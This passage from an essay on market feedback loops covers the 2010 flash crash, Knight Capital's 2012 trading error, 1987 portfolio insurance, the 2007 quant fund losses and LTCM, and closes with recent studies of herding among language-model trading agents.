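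The last suspect, Navinder Sarao, traded E-mini futures from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, on charges that he had contributed to the crash. He helped the government identify other market cheats, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

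Sarao's fake sell orders could have made buyers believe that far more selling was coming. If so, the program was selling into a market he had already disrupted, and it was less responsible for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think this very unlikely. His orders sat deep in the book, well away from the current price, and when they tested how imbalances at that depth affect later prices, they found little or no relationship. Based on their own simulation, they attribute the crash to the large sale and the unsettled market, as the joint report does. They wrote before Sarao pleaded guilty, but his plea establishes that he broke the law, not how far he moved the price. They concede that nobody can rule out that some trading algorithms were reacting to orders deep in the book.

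The program was probably one necessary cause of the crash among several. Whichever account is right, it had a defect, because it sold faster when its own selling made the market busier.

### A program that lost count

The 2010 program at least kept track of its own sales, and it stopped at 75,000. Two years later, a program at Knight Capital failed to stop. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

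The program was Knight's order router, which received parent orders from the rest of the firm's system and sent child orders to the exchanges until each parent order was complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to an old feature of the router called Power Peg. While Power Peg was in use, a function counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg would still work.

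In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that handled small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

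On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 executions per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion in 74 others, which means it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value.

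Knight also moved the prices it traded at. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Power Peg had no record of its trades to use as input, so a better impact model would not have helped.

Knight's staff also had trouble working out what the firm was doing. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Shares that matched no customer order piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected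 trades from several sources. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, apparently because they assumed it was to blame. Incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

### Programs that trade with each other

A firm with several trading programs can have a version of Knight's problem even if every program keeps perfect records. One program may be selling shares for a client while another, run by a different team, forecasts a rise and buys them. The market is anonymous, so neither program can detect that the other belongs to the same firm. If their orders match, the firm trades with itself. It pays fees on both sides and its holdings don't change, but everyone else sees a new price and more volume. A program that sells 9% of the volume would count these trades as part of that volume, so one of the firm's programs could make another sell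 faster.

Deliberately trading with oneself is illegal in the United States, but it can easily happen by accident. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped sharply and recovered within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. In a joint report the following year, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC found no single cause. They did find a notable amount of self-trading during those minutes, and observed that firms running several algorithms at once may trade with themselves unintentionally.

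Exchanges offer a remedy called self-match prevention. The firm marks its orders with an identity tag that other traders can't see. Before the exchange's computer matches a buy order with a sell order, it compares their tags. If the tags are the same, it cancels either the waiting order or the new one, depending on the firm's instructions.

Only the exchange's computer recognizes that two orders come from the same firm, so the programs get no information about each other. The protection doesn't work across exchanges, when the firm's teams use different tags, or when one program sells to an outsider who then sells to another of the firm's programs. It also doesn't stop one program from treating another's selling as news about the company whose stock is being sold, and selling as well. To prevent that, the firm would have to share its order records among its programs.

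### What the repairs require

In the first section's terms, the 2010 program had no information about the effects of its actions, and Knight's router kept no record of what it had done.

Subtracting the first program's own sales from the volume before taking 9% would help only a little. In the model with k = 5, this lowers steady sales from about 3,900 contracts a minute to 3,300, because most of the extra volume consists of other people's trades. The program does better if it takes 9% of the usual volume for that time of day, which its own selling can't inflate. It would then sell 1,800 contracts a minute whatever k is, and take about 42 minutes to finish. A minimum price would also have stopped it from selling into an almost empty order book. The seller can get the usual volume from earlier days' records and set a minimum price without estimating k or predicting a crash.

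Knight needed a running total of the orders entering and leaving its router. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the two. Such a control could run outside the router, without any information about how the router works. It would only have to detect when the router had sold more shares of a company than customers had asked it to sell.

So engineers can make each repair with simple bookkeeping, without giving the program a richer picture of itself, but they may not do it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined the published code of seven trading agents built on language models and found that none enforces a position limit outside the model. These are research designs with no code for placing real orders, but people may build on them. Wang and Saxena also added 400 agents that sell on falling prices to a simulated crash like the one in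 2010, which deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the model removed this effect.

Knight had also had a smaller accident. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate the prices it quoted in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A program that could distinguish a test from live trading might have avoided this. Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line about test data to a checklist.

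## How portfolio insurance changed the market it assumed in 1987

In 2010 one company's program sold faster because its own sales made the market busier. In October 1987 many institutions using portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall, had a similar problem at the same time. Their combined sales helped push prices down further. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8%.

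### Copying a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at an agreed price. Suppose a fund owns a million shares worth $100 each and buys one-year puts on all of them at an agreed price of $100. If the share price is below $100 at the end of the year, the fund can still sell at $100, so it can't lose more than it paid for the puts. With volatility of 20% a year and interest rates of zero, the Black-Scholes formula values these puts at about $8 million.

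Portfolio insurance was a way to get similar protection without buying puts. When the share price falls by $1, a put gains part of that dollar. A fund can get the same result by holding fewer shares, since it then loses less. Krause, in *Hedging and market crashes*, gives the number of shares to sell per put as 1 − N(d1), so the fund keeps the fraction N(d1). Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, and d1 rises as the share price rises relative to the agreed price. For the fund in the example, early in the year, this means:

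| Share price | Shares the fund keeps |
|---|---|
| $110 | 718,000 |
| $100 | 540,000 |
| $90 | 335,000 |
| $80 | 155,000 |

The fund starts by selling 460,000 shares. If the price drops to $90, the fund sells another 205,000, and if the price then returns to $100, the fund buys them back at a loss of about $2 million. The fund takes losses like this instead of paying for puts. A former staff member of the crash investigation explains in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the strategy was supposed to cost less than real puts. It does if share prices swing less than option prices imply.

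The Black-Scholes formula assumes that the share price S changes over a short time dt by

dS = mS dt + sS dW

where m is the average growth rate, s is the volatility and dW is a random shock. The equation has no term for the fund's own trades. The price follows the same path whether the fund sells 205,000 shares or none, so the formula treats the fund as a price taker. It also assumes that the fund can trade continuously. If the price jumps from $100 to $80 before the fund can sell anything, the fund loses $10.8 million, compared with about $7 million if it could have sold all the way down.

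Both assumptions are reasonable for one small fund. They are much less reasonable if thousands of millions of dollars follow the same table.

### What the insurers sold

The main record of the crash is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. Under a typical model, an insurer would sell over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, which matches the table above.

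Prices began to fall on Wednesday, October 14, after bad trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

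On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of the futures volume that didn't involve market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. One institution expected heavy selling of futures, so it began selling shares as well at about 10:30 a.m. It sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each before stopping at around 2 p.m. This did little to relieve the pressure on the market, because arbitrageurs were already buying cheap futures and selling shares, which carried the pressure from one market to the other.

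Like an Almgren-Chriss schedule, the insurers' tables predicted the trades the insurers would make, but the predictions were wrong. According to the Brady report, even on Monday the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required. They had assumed the market could absorb their sales, a belief the report calls an "illusion of liquidity".

The CFTC (1988) rejected the "cascade" theory of the crash, in which portfolio insurers' futures sales and arbitrage drive each other in a downward spiral. It argued that the theory describes at most a limited realignment of futures and share prices, which results from a general change in prices rather than causing it. *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

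London's fall supports the doubters, because its market was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. But a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so part of that fall was a delayed response to Friday's losses in America.

Tuesday's trading, however, makes it hard to believe that futures selling had no effect on share prices beyond a technical realignment. The Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which shut most of the insurers out of the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is not a clean test of the insurers' influence, because the suspension also removed the alarming gap between futures and share prices and left buyers with no cheaper alternative to shares.

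The insurers' sales still seem too small to explain the size of the fall. Under the square-root law, with Y = 0.5 and a daily volatility of 2%, even an order equal to a normal day's volume should move the price by only 1%. Other estimates are much higher. Kyle and Obizhaeva measure time in market events instead of seconds, and argue that apparently small imbalances can then explain large crashes. But an earlier draft of their paper, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013), still predicted a fall only about half as large as the real one. So either something else caused much of the fall, or the insurers' sales moved the price far more than sales of that size usually do.

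### Selling that looks like bad news

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, offer a reason the impact could have been so large. In their model, investors use the price as evidence of what shares are worth. A lower price makes shares look cheaper, but it also suggests that somebody has bad news. If investors don't realize that the sellers are following a rule, they lower their estimates of the shares' value and don't buy.

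A simplified example shows how much further the price can fall when buyers mistake insurance sales for a response to bad news. Suppose buyers will buy the insurers' shares only if the price is 1% below what they think the shares are worth. If they recognize the sales as insurance, their estimate stays the same and the price falls by 1%. If they attribute 80% of any fall to bad news, a 1% fall lowers their estimate by 0.8%, and the shares look only 0.2% too cheap. The price has to fall by 5% before the discount reaches 1%.

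The insurers' rule then requires more sales in response to this fall. Suppose buyers need a 0.1% discount to absorb the sales that follow each 1% fall. If they recognize that those sales come from the rule, a 1% fall caused by real news grows to 1.1%. If they attribute 80% of falls to news, it grows to 2%. At 90%, every 1% fall leads to another 1% fall, and the decline continues until something outside this simple model stops it, such as investors who trust their own estimates. In every case, the rule requires the insurers to sell the same number of shares after a given fall. Only the buyers' interpretation of the selling changes, as with the market makers in Kyle's model.

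Jacobs (1997), in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, reports that in Gennotte and Leland's full model, insured assets making up 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if nobody else is aware of the insurers' trading plans. If everyone is fully informed, the fall is 1%.

These results come from a model, not from measurements of the crash, and 1987 doesn't fit either extreme well. Households directly owned 60% of American shares, worth about $2.25 trillion, so the insured portfolios came to only about 2% of the market. Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that accurate estimates of the potential selling had been public for months, though people disagreed about whether it would affect prices much. However, someone who knows that insurers hold $60 billion of shares may still be unable to tell whether a particular order comes from an insurer. Leland had also co-founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein,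 the leading seller of portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in an explanation that blamed secrecy rather than the product.

### Announcing the trades

If misunderstanding causes most of the damage, insurers could reduce their impact by announcing their trades in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. Its supporters argue that insurers have nothing to hide, because they aren't selling on private information. The economist Merton Miller, whom Jacobs quotes, thought that announcements during the crash might have brought in buyers sooner.

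Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer analyzed the idea in 1991. Their model has traders who announce their orders, traders who also need to trade but don't announce, and speculators who must pay to take part. Announcing an order identifies it as not based on private information and gives speculators time to prepare. The larger the announced order, the more speculators find it worthwhile to enter the market. Announcing usually lowers the trader's own costs, which fits Barone and Lillo's evidence from Hyperliquid. The effect on everyone else is ambiguous, partly because the orders that remain anonymous are more likely to come from people with private information.

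What a portfolio insurer will sell tomorrow depends on tomorrow's price, so announcing a single order would not fully reveal its plans. The economist Sanford Grossman therefore suggested that insurers publish how much they would need to trade at various price levels. Buying real puts would reveal similar information. If many funds want protection, the price of puts rises at once and attracts people willing to provide it. A fund that plans to copy a put gives no such signal until it starts selling. According to Jacobs, funds copied puts instead of buying them partly because regulators limited how many a large investor could hold.

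### A rule that other people can trigger

Some traders in 1987 understood what the insurers were doing, but this did not calm the market. The Brady report describes a few aggressive institutions that could predict the insurers' sales and see that the insurers were falling behind on them. These institutions sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices after the insurers had sold. Critics of sunshine trading worry that announcing trades in advance would attract more of this selling.

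Publishing a rule creates a further risk, since other people may be able to trigger it. A common requirement for models of market impact is that no round trip, in which a trader buys and sells the same number of shares, should be profitable on average. In *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints*, Nicolai and Risteska (2025) prove that a market can meet this requirement and still become open to manipulation once some investors follow a known rule based on prices.

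Their simplest example, adapted here to portfolio insurance, has two trading dates and purely temporary impact. The price is $50, and every 100,000 shares of net selling lowers it by $1 for that date only. A trader sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $49. Buying them back on the second date would by itself raise the price to $51, so the round trip would lose $200,000. But if the first sale makes insurers sell 300,000 shares on the second date, net selling on that date is 200,000 shares, the trader buys back at $48, and the round trip makes $100,000. In general, the round trip is profitable if the insurers' rule makes them sell more than twice as many shares as the trader first sold.

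Nicolai and Risteska also test a modern relative of portfolio insurance, funds that reduce their holdings when recent prices have been volatile. In their simulations with a single risky asset, the market is safe from this kind of manipulation only while the funds' combined holdings are below about a sixth of a day's trading volume. At a full day's volume, it is open to manipulation in 67% of the simulated conditions. The danger is greatest in calm markets, because when measured volatility is low, a trader can raise it sharply by pushing the price one way and then back, without holding a large position for long. The paper calculates what would be profitable under assumed market conditions and doesn't show that anyone has done it.

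The two kinds of announcement therefore carry different risks. If a fund announces that it will sell a million shares on Thursday, other traders can sell ahead of it, but the amount is fixed. If it announces how many shares it will sell at each price, they can change the amount by moving the price. In Gennotte and Leland's model, publishing the rule still helps, because buyers no longer mistake the insurers' sales for bad news. But the trader who sets off the rule remains anonymous, so buyers may well mistake that trader's sales for bad news. Nicolai and Risteska recommend delaying the fund's response to a price change, which makes the feedback less explosive without requiring secrecy.

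### Reflexivity and performativity

In the feedback loop described so far, a lower price leads to sales, which lower the price further. Two well-known theories describe the crash in broader terms.

The investor George Soros is known for the idea of reflexivity, that market participants' beliefs and the market influence each other. In *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, he argued that liquidity, or the illusion of it, becomes harmful beyond a certain point because it encourages people to follow trends. His argument extends the feedback loop to the period before prices fell. Pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance typically bought more shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly, and the Brady report finds that this contributed to the rise in prices earlier in 1987. Their belief that selling would be easy thus helped raise prices and increased the number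 of shares they would later need to sell.

Reflexivity is less useful for estimating the size of an effect. Soros cited a 6.7% fall in January 1988 as proof, arguing that only trend-following could explain it. This is weak evidence, because the same reasoning would count any fall without an obvious cause in the theory's favor. Gennotte and Leland's model, though simplified, at least predicts that the same sales will do less damage if people know about them.

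The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studies performativity, or how using an economic theory can change the economy it describes. According to MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, whose argument Brisset summarizes, the Black-Scholes formula succeeded on the Chicago options exchange between 1973 and 1987 partly because traders used it to anticipate option prices, and this use made it more accurate. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford describe the opposite effect, in which trades made to hedge with a model disrupt the price movements the model assumes. Their main example is the 1987 crash.

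This goes beyond the feedback loop by separating two uses of the formula. Traders who used it to quote option prices moved those prices toward the formula's values, but insurers who used it to sell shares moved share prices away from the smooth path the formula assumes. An insurer could therefore have checked the formula against option prices every day and found that it fit better each year, without learning whether its own hedging would work. But the insurer would still need an impact model to estimate the size at which its trades begin to do harm, because the theory doesn't specify it.

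### How the seller looks from outside

A portfolio insurer would have found it hard to model its own market impact accurately. Measurements from 1986 would have come from a market with far fewer insured shares, where other traders had less reason to watch for insurance selling. By October 1987, the effect of the same sale also depended on whether buyers mistook it for bad news and how much more selling they expected. To predict its impact, the insurer would have needed some idea of how its decision rule looked to other traders and how many of them used a similar one.

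Like Kyle's insider, an insurer can rely on a measured impact coefficient as long as other people's beliefs stay the same. The coefficient becomes unreliable when the insurer grows, or changes or publishes its trading rule. In 1987, managers, clients and regulators made those decisions, not the programs that calculated how many shares to sell. A firm could have limited the amount of money it insured, or bought real puts where the rules allowed, without changing the program.

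## The August 2007 losses of funds running the same strategy

Estimates of how much portfolio insurers might sell were public before the 1987 crash, but none existed for the quantitative hedge funds of 2007, which picked stocks with computer models and kept their positions secret. In the second week of August 2007, many of these funds had the worst losses in their history within three days. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row. If returns followed the usual bell curve, nobody should see even one such move in the lifetime of the universe, so the models behind that figure had left something out.

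Each fund bought hundreds of stocks that its model predicted would do well and sold short a similar value of stocks that it predicted would do badly. If the whole market falls, the gains on the second group roughly cancel the losses on the first. This doesn't protect a fund when another fund that owns the same stocks has to sell them.

### Three bad days and a rebound

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see any fund's positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type on American share prices. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight of stock i is

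w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where R_i is the stock's return on the previous day, R_m is the average return, and N is the number of stocks, about 3,600 in 2007. A stock that trailed the average by 3% gets three times the position of one that trailed by 1%. The strategy makes money when the previous day's unusual moves partly reverse.

| August 2007 | Basic return | Return with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
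| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

For each dollar of capital, the basic version holds a dollar of long positions and a dollar of short positions. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52% in 2006. The leveraged version holds four dollars of each, mostly borrowed, which is probably closer to what real funds did. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what it had earned with 2:1 in 1998.

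The leveraged strategy had lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. Khandani and Lo put its loss for the whole week at only 1.72%, which they calculated by adding up the daily percentages. That figure is correct for a fund that kept its positions the same size while its capital shrank, which would have raised its leverage to about 11:1 by Thursday evening. A fund that reset its leverage to 8:1 every day would have lost about 5.5%, because its positions were smaller when the strategy rebounded on Friday. A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have missed the rebound.

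A large, slow sale would produce this pattern. Suppose a big fund starts selling a stock on Monday and needs several days to finish. The price drops, so the simulated strategy buys the stock on Tuesday as one of Monday's losers, and then the price drops again. Once the selling ends, the price recovers and the strategy earns back much of what it lost.

On Tuesday and Wednesday, the S&P 500 rose, and bonds, currencies and commodities did nothing unusual. Bad economic news was therefore an unlikely cause, and so was the sale of an ordinary share portfolio, which would have pushed the whole market down. Khandani and Lo infer that somebody was closing one or more large market-neutral portfolios by selling the stocks they held and buying back the ones sold short. They suspect a firm that needed cash after losing money on mortgages in July. Other funds with the same stocks then lost money, and many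 of them had to sell on Wednesday and Thursday because of their own risk limits or their lenders' demands.

MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007) describes 200 quantitative specialists meeting in New York one Wednesday after the markets closed. Even at this meeting, each fund had good reason not to tell the others what it owned.

That secrecy also limits the evidence. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and say that they "may be far off the mark". They can't identify the seller or tell whether prices recovered on Friday because the selling had stopped or because new investors had noticed the bargains. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions and found evidence of a brief wave of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of Monday, August 6, a day before the simulated strategy began to lose money. Market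 makers partly withdrew from August 8. Khandani and Lo also found signs that funds were closing such portfolios from July until the end of the year. A single forced sale therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, but the later evidence still supports the idea that funds with similar portfolios hurt each other by selling.

### The imitators of Long-Term Capital Management

The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when bond trading nearly destroyed the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). LTCM bought assets it considered slightly underpriced, sold short similar assets it considered slightly overpriced, and waited for the prices to converge. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell Transport shared the income of one oil group in a fixed 60:40 ratio, but their shares often traded at a different ratio. Such gaps are small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to profit from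 them. In August 1997 it managed $126 billion of assets with $6.7 billion of its own capital.

A year later Russia defaulted on some of its bonds, and investors rushed into the safest assets. LTCM typically owned the riskier asset in each pair and had sold the safer one short, so it lost on many trades at once. A group of banks rescued it in a deal coordinated by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

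In *Arbitrage*, a chapter that draws on interviews with LTCM's partners and other traders, MacKenzie argues that this leaves out part of the cause. LTCM's leverage of about 27:1 in early 1998 made it vulnerable, but the five biggest investment banks averaged the same ratio at the end of that year. MacKenzie adds that LTCM's success had attracted imitators, whose overlapping positions formed a "superportfolio". When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest.

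Firms could imitate LTCM without knowing its models. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie how less experienced firms had copied LTCM's founders when the founders still worked at the bank Salomon Brothers. If Salomon bought a bond that looked only slightly cheap in another firm's model, that firm inferred that the bond looked very cheap in Salomon's better model. It then adjusted its own model to match. To people inside the firm, the resulting valuation seemed independent. LTCM later tried to hide its trades by using different partners for the two halves of each one, but a bank that saw one half could often guess the other.

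The effect on LTCM's risk depends on how strongly its positions moved together. Over five years of data, the correlations between them were typically 0.1 or lower, and LTCM ran its analyses at about 0.3 to be safe. For twenty positions that each typically gain or lose $10 million a year, the typical gain or loss on the whole portfolio is:

| Correlation between positions | Typical yearly gain or loss |
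|---|---|
| 0.1 | $76 million |
| 0.3 | $116 million |
| 1 | $200 million |

Italian bonds and oil company shares had almost no economic connection, but they became connected when the same group of traders held both and needed cash. LTCM knew this could happen. Its staff included a former associate director of the Brady task force and Gérard Gennotte, co-author of the 1990 model of the 1987 crash. But it estimated its correlations mostly from calmer years, when its imitators had not all had to sell at once.

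MacKenzie's interviewees from LTCM had an obvious reason to blame imitators rather than their own judgment. But several traders outside the firm also said the positions were widely shared, and MacKenzie argues that the rush to safety alone wouldn't explain some of the price moves, which went against it.

### Why a fund can't count the others

Suppose a fund sells 1% of a day's volume in each of its stocks. Under the square-root law, with Y = 0.5 and a daily volatility of 2%, its selling should lower each price by 0.1%. Nineteen similar funds sell the same amount of the same stocks that day. Together the twenty sell 20% of the volume, and prices fall by 0.5 × 2% × √0.2, or 0.45%. The fund subtracts the 0.1% it expected and attributes the other 0.35% to bad news about the companies, when its competitors' selling caused it. The fund makes this mistake even though its records are perfect and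 its impact model is correct for a fund that trades alone.

The fund also can't do much about the fall. If it didn't sell, the other nineteen would still lower prices by 0.44%. But if all twenty funds ran the same program and its developer changed it not to sell that day, the whole 0.45% fall would disappear, about forty times the effect of withholding one fund's order.

Leverage can turn this into a chain reaction. With 8:1 leverage, a fund loses 0.8% of its capital if its long positions fall by 0.1% and its short positions rise by 0.1%. If they move by 0.45% instead, it loses 3.6%. The fund's own impact would never trigger a rule to cut positions after a 3% loss in a day, but in this example the rule is triggered at all twenty funds at once.

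Stein (2009) argues in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that traders generally can't know in real time how many others are using the same model, though they can sometimes get a clue from the price. A trader who thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it at $49.90 can tell that other buyers have already closed most of the gap. But a momentum trader, who buys stocks because they have recently risen, has no such reference point. If other momentum traders push the price up, the rise looks like another reason to buy, and together they can push the price well past what the shares are worth. Even a good estimate of value only helps a trader judge how much others have bought so far, not how many of them would have to sell after a bad week.

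Disappointing profits are another clue. *Trading in Crowded Markets* uses a model from Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang in which traders who underestimate how many others share their information take larger positions, trade more aggressively and earn less than they expect. The quantitative funds' profits had shrunk for years before 2007. But better trading technology and calmer markets could also explain the decline, and according to Khandani and Lo, the funds usually responded by borrowing more.

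The economists Dong Lou and Christopher Polk tried to measure crowding from public prices. If many momentum traders buy and sell the same stocks at the same times, those stocks should move together more than general market movements can explain. Lou and Polk call this extra correlation comomentum. Momentum stocks tended to keep their gains when comomentum was low and to lose them later when it was high, as one would expect if crowded buying had pushed prices too far. However, the measure detects trading, not ownership, so twenty funds that hold the same stocks without trading barely affect it until they start to sell. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) argue that crowded positions expose traders to more crash risk, and that the danger is greatest in strategies based on well-known pricing anomalies, since anyone can read about those.

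In June and July 2025, many quantitative stock funds again lost money at the same time. The losses only partly fit the pattern of 2007. Heavily shorted stocks rose, as they would if funds with the same short positions were buying them back. But the losses built up over several weeks, without the three-day collapse followed by a one-day rebound that was the best evidence of forced selling in 2007. A change in what ordinary investors wanted to buy could have caused the same losses.

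### Traders built on the same language model

The funds of 2007 wrote their own programs, though they trained them on the same historical data and often bought the same risk software. Trading agents built on language models may share the same model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), including the same Andrew Lo, gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market and recorded what each would buy or sell. They removed the part of each model's decisions that followed the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the rest agreed across models.

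The agreement limits how much a market gains from having many traders. If each trader's remaining behavior has variance v and any two traders have correlation c, the average over N traders has variance

(1 − c)v/N + cv

Only the first term shrinks as traders join. With the values Ross and colleagues measured (v about 0.021 and cv about 0.010), the average of twenty traders has about ten times the variance it would have if they were independent.

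More capable models agreed more with each other. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several providers may not help much. This result rests on 21 overlapping pairs formed from only seven models, so the statistical test probably overstates its certainty. Agreement also doesn't necessarily mean error, because the descriptions included price trends and analysts' views, and two good models might sensibly react to these in the same way.

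In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues put copies of one language model in a simulated one-asset market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each trader could see a noisy signal of it. The more of the market the copies made up, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Agreement helped here because the copies agreed on something roughly true. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on which model was used.

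The third experiment added eight pieces of commentary to every round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. This time, the price was further from the true value when the language models had a larger share of the market. When they made up the whole market, the gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was mixed.

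The experimenters supplied this error and told the agents to act on it, so the result doesn't show how often real agents would fall for a false story. It also doesn't separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared information. In each market, every agent ran the same model and read the same commentary, while the random traders read nothing. Human traders who believed the same commentary could have done just as badly.

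### A shared model or a shared rule?

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) uses a simulation of automated wealth management to separate the two kinds of similarity. Each client has an agent that forms views on 20 stocks, trades on them, and checks the client's risk every day. The views are partly common to all agents, partly specific to the company that provides the underlying model, and partly personal. Half of the agents sell when market volatility exceeds a set limit, and 30% halve their client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Prices respond to the agents' orders according to the square-root law. The agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli based the correlation of their views on Ross and colleagues' measurements.

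One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. With that concentration, the agents' views vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed market-wide selling by no more than about 5%. An agent that rates one stock highly mostly sells another to buy it, so shared opinions move money between stocks, whereas daily risk rules make agents sell everything at once.

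Kohli measures the damage as the five-day fall that the agents themselves cause in the worst 1% of cases. It was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Agents that reviewed clients continuously did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as agents with the same views that reviewed each client once a month, on different days, though these ratios come from only three runs each and are imprecise. When Kohli replayed the prices of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, that year's crash was almost 9 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, the final fall was slightly smaller because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

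Giving agents different settings for their risk rules reduced the worst falls by 52%, and spreading their trades over five days reduced them by 24%. Using both, plus a cap on the agents' total trading on extreme days, reduced them by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to each agent's opinions made the falls slightly worse and greatly increased trading.

Provider concentration still matters when something goes wrong at a single provider. False information that reached only the agents of a provider with 80% of the market lowered prices by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10%. The market studied by Ross and colleagues had only one asset, which helps explain why their results differ from Kohli's. Agents that turned pessimistic had nothing else to buy, so a shared opinion led to market-wide selling.

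Kohli leaves out investors who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them, and nobody yet knows how much of the market such agents will manage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) worry more about shared signals. In their model, correlated AI predictions affect the prices that AI models later learn from, and they estimate that this makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. But they infer how many institutions use AI partly from how similar the institutions' holdings have become, and holdings can converge for many other reasons, as they did when other funds copied LTCM.

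### Who could count the agents

The Bank of England has moved from watching for this problem to simulating it. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank denied that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

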